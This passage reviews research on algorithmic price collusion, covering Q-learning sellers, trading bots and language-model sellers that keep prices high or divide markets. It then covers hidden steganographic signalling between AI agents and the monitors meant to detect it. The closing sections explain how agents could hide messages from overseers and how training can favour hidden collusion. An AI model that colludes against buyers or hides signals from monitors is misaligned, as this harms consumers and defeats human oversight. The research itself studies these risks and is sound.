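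The sellers' mistakes were small. In about half the sessions, each seller's pricing was the best available reply to the other's, and on average sellers gave up only 0.2 percent of the value they could have earned.

Klein (2021) found collusion among Q-learning sellers that take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, and each seller responds only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues caution that holding prices fixed may itself make coordination easier. Their 2021 paper studies sellers that observe their rivals imperfectly. Such a seller may have to infer a rival's price cut from its own poor sales, which weak demand can also cause. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that whether collusion lasts then depends on how much the sellers can observe.

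### The dispute over genuine and apparent collusion

Learning algorithms can also end up at high prices without punishing anyone. Suppose two sellers without memory choose only between prices of 1.47 and 1.92, and consider only immediate profit. Each has tried the low price only when its rival was also charging it, and estimates its profit at that price as 0.22. Its estimate for the high price, which both now charge, is 0.34. Undercutting would earn 0.37, but with a learning rate of 0.15, one attempt raises the estimate for the low price only to 0.24, so the seller returns to the high price. The low price's estimate would overtake the high price's only after about ten attempts, with the rival staying at 1.92 throughout. If exploration fades before then, both sellers keep charging the high price.

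Calvano and colleagues (2023) call this kind of outcome spurious collusion, and use "genuine" only for collusion that keeps prices high through reward and punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers whose experimentation is bounded can lock in high prices this way, for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the seemingly collusive prices in Q-learning simulations to poor exploration. Other simulations cited in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* show no collusion when sellers explore enough.

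Banchio and Mantegazza trace high prices to how the algorithms learn. They studied sellers without memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each seller gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do. Each learner updates only the value of the action it took, so the two learners' estimates can become linked, rising and falling together, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. The pair then alternates between phases of cooperation and undercutting.

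Asker and colleagues (2022) found that the remedy is to change the learning rule. A seller that knows its rival's price and the demand for its product can calculate what every price would have earned and update all its entries each period. In the example above, the low price's value would pass 0.34 after about ten periods, even if the seller never charged that price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a formal proof that updating every entry prevents spontaneous coupling. Two sellers with the same data and the same profit goal can therefore end up at different prices because their programmers chose different update rules.

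Den Boer and colleagues examined how Q-learning works and concluded that it would not easily lead to collusion. There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) challenge the forced-deviation test. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports that Epivent and Lambin found Q-learning sellers punish a rival's price increases as well as its cuts, even after settling below the competitive price. Punishing an increase does not protect a high price, so a seller's response to a forced cut might only be a reaction to an unfamiliar state, for which it has poor estimates.

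The original experiment answers part of this criticism. Δ tended to be highest when the sellers explored a great deal and learned slowly, and they started raising prices long before exploration ended. Too little exploration therefore cannot be the only cause of high prices. Memory also mattered, although neither lock-in nor spontaneous coupling requires it. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) addresses the objection about price increases. Its sellers, which use a neural network instead of the table, lowered their prices after a rival's cut but generally tolerated a rival's increase, as they would need to do to enforce a high price. This shows that learned punishment can be selective, but not that it was selective in the earlier table-based experiments. A forced-deviation test is much more convincing when it includes forced increases as well as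 cuts.

### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can arise without threats and without any failure to maximise profit. Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that one or the other is necessary. In their model, two sellers with no costs offer the same product, and a buyer takes the cheaper offer at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is almost zero.

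One seller moves first and commits to a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule whose long-run average profit is at least as high as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm. It can do well by drawing each period's price at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller does.

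For example, suppose the second seller's lottery gives a price above x with probability 0.37/x, for any x from 0.37 up to 1. If the first seller charges x, it makes the sale with probability 0.37/x, so it earns 0.37 on average whatever x is. A tiny adjustment to the lottery then makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Once the first seller has learned to charge that price, the second seller makes the sale whenever the lottery gives a lower one, and it also earns 0.37 on average. The buyer therefore pays 2/e, or about 0.74, on average. The constants in the theorems are smaller, but the paper's numerical evidence also supports a price of at least 2/e.

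The second seller never responds to the first, so it cannot be making threats. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the first seller's rule meets a stricter no-regret condition, the second seller can use a lottery that leaves neither seller able to profit by switching algorithms. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases.

A detector that looks only for punishment would flag neither seller. If an investigator forced the first seller to cut its price, the second would keep drawing its prices from the same lottery. If the investigator forced the second seller to cut its price for one period, the first would barely react if its learning rule averages over a long history. Banning threats from pricing software would not help either.

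Calibrated regret is more promising. It measures what a seller would have gained by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price. The second seller's calibrated regret would be large, because it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the first seller. The first seller's would be close to zero under the stricter condition, so a regulator would have to test both sellers. The proofs cover only markets with two sellers, fixed total demand and buyers who are very sensitive to price. They also depend on one seller keeping the same algorithm while the other adapts. If both sellers use common no-regret rules in the identical-product market, prices converge to the competitive level.

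### Trading algorithms

Punishment and faulty learning can each arise in the same market, depending on the conditions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are random, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about value. A market maker sets the price. Heavy trading by one speculator moves the price towards the true value and reduces every speculator's profits, so collusion here means trading less. The algorithms remember only the previous period's asset value and price.

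When there is little noise and the other investors do little to correct the price, the speculators learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously while the price stays near the level they expect, and aggressively after it moves far from that level. Dou and colleagues prove that with more noise or more efficient prices, this strategy cannot sustain collusion even among fully rational traders.

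The simulated speculators still earned collusive profits in noisy markets because of a bias in how they learned. Aggressive trading has volatile returns. After a large unlucky loss, an algorithm may stop trading aggressively, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate of the strategy. After a lucky gain, it keeps using the strategy and corrects its estimate. Over time the speculators discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues attribute collusion through the trigger strategy to "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning bias to "artificial stupidity". A chart of the results in Goldstein (2026), *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, shows collusive profits at low and high levels of noise but not in between.

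An investigator able to rerun the algorithms could tell whether collusion rests on price triggers or comes from biased learning. Making the speculators more patient increases collusion that rests on price triggers, but has little effect on collusion that comes from biased learning. Reducing the noise strengthens trigger-based collusion and weakens the kind that comes from biased learning.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling any of this collusion, since the researchers themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent. That objection concerns the word and doesn't change the simulated profits or the less informative prices. Goldstein accepts that the algorithms have no intent, and argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of intent when algorithms do the trading.

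The same three researchers later studied algorithms that plan ahead, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. These algorithms act as speculators, trading in tandem to push the price beyond the asset's true value, which draws in investors who follow price trends. The algorithms then close their positions at a profit. According to Goldstein, they learn this without communicating, while the simpler Q-learning traders do not behave this way.

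Goldstein also argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets, because algorithms cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. But the simulated market itself can still be unrealistic. In the collusion experiments, every speculator ran the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues describe this uniformity as instrumental to both mechanisms, though not necessary.

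### Which results survive more realistic conditions

Most simulations have sellers reset their prices simultaneously or in strict turns. Conjeaud and colleagues instead had two Q-learning sellers update at random times, and varied how often their updates coincided. Sellers without memory kept prices high only if they often updated together, because otherwise their estimates could not change together. The same was true of sellers that responded to their rival's average price since their own last update. But sellers that could see their rival's current price still colluded when their updates rarely coincided. Spontaneous coupling therefore looks fragile outside the laboratory, but learned punishment is a realistic concern wherever sellers can monitor each other's live prices.

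The researchers identified punishment by comparing how trained and untrained sellers reacted to a price cut. Untrained sellers are a useful control because they also react to the cut, but only according to their arbitrary starting values.

Many firms set prices with a much simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the most profitable price on that curve, and repeat. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that this method can raise prices when the demand curve leaves out competitors. They note that den Boer and colleagues found that simpler methods outperform Q-learning, which makes this case more relevant in practice.

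Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells 12 − 3p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ its rival's. The Nash price is 2.40 and the monopoly price is 3.00. If the two prices always rise and fall together, a seller that ignores its rival finds that its sales drop by only two units for each 1.00 it adds to its price, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. It therefore estimates its demand as 12 − 2p and charges the monopoly price of 3.00, without either seller threatening the other or looking at the other's price.

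Firms' prices can become correlated even if they don't move together at the start. In the model of Baek and colleagues, firms first experiment independently and then set prices using their fitted curves. If their experimental prices are similar and lie on the same side of the Nash price, the curves move all the firms' prices in the same direction, and this correlation biases their later estimates. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points lead to high prices. If both firms start from the same average price and experiment very little, they stay there when that price is between the Nash and monopoly prices, and otherwise end at the monopoly price. The effect also appeared in simulations calibrated to the Greater Boston rental market, with varied apartments and a more realistic demand formula.

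How long firms keep experimenting strongly affects where prices settle. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that ignore competitors but keep adding random variation to their prices. If the variation continues at full strength, prices converge to the competitive level. If it fades too fast, prices can settle almost anywhere, including near the collusive price. Sellers have some reason to cut back on experimentation because continuing it permanently reduces revenue.

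But a seller can also include its rivals' prices in its demand model, and Wu and Zeevi find that sellers who do so earn more than those who don't. When every seller does so, prices converge to the competitive level without the permanent cost of experimentation. In trading, by contrast, Dou and colleagues argue that speculators would avoid better algorithms because adopting one would start a race that leaves everybody with little profit. This requires each speculator to anticipate the race, whereas in Wu and Zeevi's market a seller earns more with the better demand model whatever the others do. High prices that depend on ignoring competitors should therefore be less durable where sellers can cheaply collect each other's prices, which is also where learned punishment is easiest to sustain.

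## Language models as competing sellers

Q-learning sellers start with no knowledge of their market and may need years of price data before they settle, whereas a language model can set a plausible price on its first day from a paragraph of plain-English instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. The paper tests whether language-model sellers would keep prices high, and later studies have reused its design.

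### The standard experiment

Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one seller in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods, and each period had four steps:

1. Each model received instructions to maximise its user's profit in the long run, along with its unit cost and some text discouraging extremely high prices.
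2. It also received a table of the last 100 periods, showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period.
3. It explained its reasoning, wrote new notes on its plans and insights, and named a price.
4. The simulation calculated both sellers' sales and profits from the two prices.

The notes matter because a language model has no memory between calls. When Fish and colleagues deleted them in a market with only one seller, 6 of 12 runs settled on the monopoly price, compared with all 12 when the model kept its notes. The models weren't given the demand formula or told that their rival was a program, and their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

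Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed by only a few lines. The "profit wording" told the model to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting wording" suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and pointed out that a seller that undercuts its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times.

Prices ended above the Nash level under both wordings. With the undercutting wording they averaged 1.69, and Δ was about 0.55. With the profit wording they were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, models with the profit wording also consistently answered that a lower price would sell more, so the undercutting wording gave no new information. The extra lines seem to have changed how much this fact influenced the models' pricing.

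Wording could also have the opposite of its intended effect. Impatient sellers should find collusion harder to sustain, so the researchers changed the undercutting wording to say that earlier profit is always better than later. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the models' notes became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

Prices stayed high with a stronger model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the profit wording. Prices averaged 1.79 and Δ was about 0.43. A compliance officer would find nothing improper in either set of instructions. Asking the model would not help, since ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

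### Do the models avoid price wars?

The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and an automated comparison of meanings classified 221 of those as about avoiding one. Most came from models with the profit wording. But a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues changed the notes to see whether the prices would change too.

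In one experiment, researchers reset each run to an early period, replaced one model's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and let it choose its next price. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the model's notes can't explain both results, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. The price-war sentence had a larger effect on models given the undercutting prompt wording (0.058) than on those given the profit wording (0.020), perhaps because theoness with the profit wording were already avoiding price wars. But a rise of 0.039 is about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars is one cause among several.

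The evidence that the models punished each other is weaker. In a statistical analysis of the later periods, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller predicted a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period under the profit wording, and 0.002 under the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But in this market, a seller that maximized only its immediate profit would respond to the same cut with a larger one, of about 0.04.

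A replication also failed to find the same link between high prices and strong responses to other sellers' prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit wording again produced higher prices, although only 76 percent of runs with that wording ended above the Nash price. But the sellers responded more strongly to each other's prices under the undercutting wording, where prices were lower.

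### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each taking a different product. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms two commodities to produce. In their main setting, one firm could produce the first commodity for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and each commodity's price was 100 minus half its total output. Each run lasted 50 rounds. The models running the firms saw the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but couldn't communicate.

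If the firms competed, each would produce both commodities and earn about 1,444 per round. If each withdrew from the commodity that cost it more to produce, it could charge the monopoly price of 70 for the other one and earn 1,800. A firm that returned to its rival's market for one round could earn another 200. But if that restored competition, it would earn about 356 less in every later round.

In a representative run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each commodity ended up with a single producer. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73 percent of its competitive level. Full monopoly would have reduced it to 67 percent. Firms never returned to a market they had left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an implicit understanding that the rival would retaliate. However, the researchers did not force a firm to return, so the models may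 not have discovered that returning would bring a short-term profit.

Each firm has a cost advantage in one commodity, so some specialisation would be innocent. A run with costs of 49 and 50 is more telling, because competing firms would have split each market almost evenly, yet the GPT-4.1 firms still divided the markets between them. Many of the six models tested could divide markets, but only a few cut production enough to harm buyers. An investigator looking for matching prices among rivals would have nothing to compare, because each product has only one seller once the markets are divided.

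### Markets that mix different models

In both experiments, the competing sellers used the same model, but real competitors may buy their software from different vendors. Lee therefore tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model in the four-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee used a shortened form of the profit wording, showed the models the last 20 periods, and let them write themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each.

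The 11 combinations of sellers were four markets with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

| Sellers | Δ | Average Δ of the same models in single-model markets | Price | Settled runs out of 20 |
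|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
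| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

When sellers faced only copies of themselves, Claude captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion and Gemini captured 72 percent. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent on average. In half their runs, they undercut each other a cent at a time until prices were near the Nash level, and in the other half, prices settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The DeepSeek sellers described both outcomes as tacit collusion in their notes.

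The GPT sellers captured none of the gain, but they weren't competing. Their average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, high enough to drive many buyers away, and in two others they fell below cost. On average, buyers were slightly worse off than under a cartel. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its own.

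Gemini sellers made a similar mistake in four runs. They stayed at 3.00, the price they had all opened with, and earned less than half the Nash profit, but described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

### Why mixing models did not reliably lower prices

Δ averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most collusive of the 11 combinations was mixed, Gemini with Claude, so an investigator who assumed that only identical algorithms collude would have ruled it out.

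Lee explains the differences by where each model starts and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, whatever market they were in. (The instructions allowed prices from 0 to 5, so Claude's choice may be the midpoint.) Prices then fell for about 30 periods as sellers reacted to each other. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed their prices, and the market stayed near the level it had reached. Prices started and ended higher in markets with Gemini. Claude started lower, and DeepSeek sellers pulled its prices down further before it stopped reacting.

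The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. On Lee's main test, no mixed market differed significantly from its single-model counterparts after correction for seven comparisons. On a second test, only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive, and ten of its 20 runs ended near the Nash price. Every mixed market contained a GPT seller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having four different models from the effect of having one that never settles.

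GPT had a much clearer effect on stability. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, against 102 of 120 without them. The GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding. A detector that looks for unusually rigid prices would therefore miss many markets with a GPT seller, including some with high prices.

### Why the price leader earned less than its followers

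In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. At exactly those prices, each Gemini seller would serve 19.6 percent of buyers and earn 0.167, while each DeepSeek seller would serve 25.0 percent and earn 0.197. This difference in profit is about a quarter of the total gain from collusion. Gemini sellers raised the price for everyone by starting high, and DeepSeek sellers took some of their customers by charging slightly less.

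The difference lasted because Gemini rarely responded. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18 percent of the time. Lee counted any undercut of at least a cent, so these rates don't show how the models would respond to a large one, but they suggest that inertia, rather than regular punishment, kept many of these prices high.

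In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and GPT again earned the least. Economists have long predicted that a price leader will earn less than its followers. Fish and colleagues saw this when they paired their two wordings, with the seller given the profit wording charging more but earning less than the seller given the undercutting wording.

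In the shared market, DeepSeek's sellers reached a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini's reached 0.59, so both were much better off than under competition. An investigator who blamed whoever profited most would therefore accuse DeepSeek. But replacing Gemini would have lowered prices far more than replacing DeepSeek, because four Gemini sellers on their own reached a Δ of 0.72, while four DeepSeek sellers reached only 0.24. Accusing Gemini, the leader, also has a drawback, because it gained less from the high prices than DeepSeek did.

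### Which interventions reduce collusion

The simplest intervention is to tell the models not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in the two-commodity market of Lin and colleagues, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They scored each run from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceeded competitive levels.

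Without any intervention, 50 percent of 90 runs reached the most severe level. When the instructions prohibited collusion and market division, 44.4 percent did. The average score barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02, and for GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The prohibition did not change how profitable it was to divide the market. Pairs of different models scored about as high as pairs of the same model, which supports Lee's finding that different models can collude.

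External enforcement worked much better. A separate program monitored the firms' public output for signs such as sudden moves in the same direction and persistent specialisation. It could issue warnings, fine a firm 35 to 100 percent of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market. Each model was notified of its current status every round. The most severe level fell to 5.6 percent of runs, and the average score fell to 1.82. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a profit-seeking firm will comply if the probability of detection times the penalty at least equals the gain from collusion.

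But the enforcement program monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to score the outcome. A firm could therefore improve its score by producing just enough of the second commodity to avoid a fine. Profits did fall by about 16 percent, although the fines account for some of that. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Because the experiment included no firms known to be competing, it can't show how often the program would punish innocent firms.

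Garra's mitigation study tested three other interventions in the pricing market. The table shows a price-based version of the index, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. There were seven runs for each wording and intervention.

| Intervention | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the instructions | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
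| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning was that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It reduced prices under the profit wording, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. This is a better result than Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues got from their prohibition, possibly because the warning mentioned penalties. The difference could also be chance, since the test used only one model and seven runs.

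The damages scheme subtracted a penalty from the profit shown to each model, without explanation. The penalty was the estimated probability of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharges, with older overcharges counting for less. The probability rose when the average price over 25 periods stayed well above the Nash level. If two sellers had held the monopoly price, their profit would eventually have fallen from about 34 to 17, below the 22 they would earn at the Nash price. High prices therefore looked unprofitable, and a search of the models' notes found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. However, the regulator had to know the Nash price to calculate the penalty.

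The random seller charged between 1.43 and 1.52 and took customers from the other two. Its presence alone lowered the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.39, and the language models' prices fell below 1.39. Some of this drop is ordinary competition from an additional seller, so the drop doesn't show that the random seller disrupted coordination. A regulator would also have to find or create a real business to act as the random seller.

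### Limits of the experiments

All of these markets are simulations with simple demand. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern after adding small random changes in demand, but in every experiment the sellers' costs stayed fixed throughout a run. A seller that stops adjusting its price loses little in such a market. If costs changed every week, the inertia that kept prices high in Lee's experiment would cost sellers much more.

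Cost also restricted the choice of models. Lee used the cheapest ones available, and Garra chose DeepSeek-V3.1 partly because GPT-4 was too expensive. Weak models may charge high prices because they fail to find a more profitable price, as the Gemini sellers did when they got stuck at 3.00. The GPT-5.2 result shows that prices can stay high even when the sellers reason much better, but it covers only one model, paired with itself.

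The models also had little history to learn from. Lee's sellers could see only the last 20 periods, so they would have had no record of any earlier price war unless they had mentioned it in their short notes. A commercial pricing tool could draw on years of records, which might help it find profitable price cuts or identify how rivals punish them.

Lee expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date as providers replace them. Even if a model doesn't change, its behavior in one market may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. DeepSeek sellers had an average Δ of 0.12 in the market with all four models, 0.24 among copies of themselves and 0.87 alongside Gemini. A regulator certifying the model before deployment would therefore need to test it with its likely rivals.

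## Signals hidden in ordinary text and actions

The sellers in these experiments could react only to prices that their rivals had to post anyway. Agents that write reports, place bids or decide when to act can also use those outputs to send messages. An output can carry a message whenever its sender has more than one acceptable way to produce it. For example, if a purchasing agent can buy from any of eight equally good suppliers, a partner that knows what each choice stands for learns three bits from it, because 2³ = 8. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

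The standard introduction to steganography is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will separate them at the first sign of a code. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. According to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Simmons had a practical case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side therefore had to know whether the other's equipment could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed.

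### When no test can find the signal

The warden has to decide whether a letter came from an innocent writer or a signalling one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test between two probability distributions. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces output x, and P_S(x) the probability that a signalling sender does. Cachin measures the difference between them by their relative entropy,

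D = Σ_x P_C(x) × log₂[P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A hiding method is perfectly secure if D is zero.

In that case, no test on the outputs alone can work, however much data the analyst has or however clever they are. Any such test flags certain outputs, and an innocent sender is exactly as likely as a signalling one to produce them. The test's detection rate therefore equals its false-positive rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

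An agent can send a hidden message without changing the distribution of its choices if it shares a secret random key with the receiver. Suppose an innocent agent would choose at random between equally good options. A signalling agent can instead use its message and the key together to determine each choice, and its choices will look just as random to anyone without the key. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* identifies a case with binary data in which requiring perfect security does not reduce how much the sender can hide.

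If the distributions differ even slightly, repeated signalling becomes detectable. Suppose innocent agents choose options A and B equally often, and signalling makes an agent choose A 60 percent of the time. D is then 0.029. Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of guilty ones, which is 98 percent for a single choice in this example. But an analyst who watches 100 independent choices by each agent and flags those that pick A at least 59 times will flag 4 percent of innocent agents and catch 62 percent of signalling ones. With 1,000 choices and a threshold of 527, the analyst will flag about 5 percent of innocent agents and miss roughly one signalling agent in a million.

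### What perfect security requires

The sender has to know what innocent behaviour looks like and imitate it exactly. Cachin points out that encrypted bits are perfectly secure if innocent prisoners also send each other random bits, but a warden would not allow that. The result therefore depends on how well the assumed distribution describes real outputs. Anderson describes a contest between the prisoners' model of ordinary text and the warden's. The warden's model improves as the warden sees more text, so the prisoners can safely hide less in each letter.

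The receiver must also be able to read a signal that the monitor cannot, but the sender and receiver need not have agreed on a secret in advance. Anderson shows that the receiver can publish a key for encrypting messages and keep the only key that decrypts them. The encrypted message looks like noise even to a monitor who knows where to find it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that achieves perfect security without a shared secret, but only when the innocent text comes from a source whose next output depends on a limited stretch of what came before.

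The theorem applies only to a warden who does no more than read the messages. It doesn't rule out detection by a warden who rewrites them, watches what the receiver does next, or examines the agents.

### What language models can hide

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gave an early account of why language models might hide signals. Training may reward an agent for achieving a goal and penalise it when an overseer sees it break a rule. If colluding helps achieve the goal, hiding the collusion lets the agent gain the reward without the penalty. Training can therefore favour hidden collusion even if nobody intended it and the agent has no wish to deceive.

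The models of the time were not very good at hidden communication. In one test, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 coordinated without alerting an overseer about 26 percent of the time. The copies agreed on a simple way of encoding messages in 56 percent of attempts, but on a complex one in only 16 percent. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk for now, but warned that GPT-4 was much more capable than earlier models.

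*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites another early experiment, by Mathew and colleagues (2024), in which hidden signalling emerged from training against an overseer. The pressure to avoid detection produced the signalling, without instructions to use a particular scheme.

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether isolated copies of a model could signal to each other without training for the task or agreeing on a code. One copy, the sender, was told which of two words was the target and wrote a description of each. A second copy, the receiver, saw both words and their descriptions and had to name the target. Both copies knew the rules of the game but shared no memory.

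Shirnin and Kudelya used 300 word pairs and played each pair twice, making each word the target once. A pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs. In the open version, the sender could write that a word was the target. In the hidden version, it had to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice. An inspector, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, then checked the descriptions for explicit signals. The table shows the percentage of successful pairs. In the last column, any trial that the inspector flagged also counts as a failure.

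| Model | Open | Hidden | Hidden, after the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00 | 96.33 | 91.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67 | 65.00 | 64.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33 | 53.67 | 38.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33 | 24.00 | 23.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00 | 8.67 | 4.67 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very little when it had to hide its signals, while the other six models lost a great deal. gpt-oss-120b lost another 15 points to the inspector because many of its signals were too obvious.

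Scores can fall below 25 percent because a receiver that always picks the same word from a pair is right in exactly one of the two rounds and scores zero. Shirnin and Kudelya also counted a trial as a failure if the sender reached its limit of 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), which included its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached this limit while reconsidering how to hide its signal, so its score is weak evidence of what it could do with a higher limit.

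Using models from different companies seems to make hidden signalling less reliable without preventing it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus played in mixed pairs on 30 word pairs, success after inspection ranged from 40 to 83 percent. The researchers had picked word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with copies of themselves, so each model's score with itself was 100 percent by construction. Some of the drop may come from that selection.

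The inspector was weak because it looked for statements or instructions that would openly identify the target and wasn't asked to find subtler patterns. One published example of a hidden signal used a simple letter puzzle that an attentive person might spot, and Shirnin and Kudelya concede that some readers would call such devices explicit. The 91.67 percent success rate therefore applies to a casual reader, and a stronger inspector would probably have caught more signals. The experiment also had no innocent senders, so it couldn't measure the inspector's false-positive rate.

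*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) reports both detection and false-positive rates for monitors watching agents that try to identify a partner through public remarks alone. When the agents had no guidance on how to signal, monitors that flagged 5 percent of innocent agents caught between 17 and 45 percent of the successful pairs. Telling the monitors what kinds of signals to look for raised this to between 27 and 54 percent. Without that information, the monitors' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.70.

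### Comparing messages with a clean baseline

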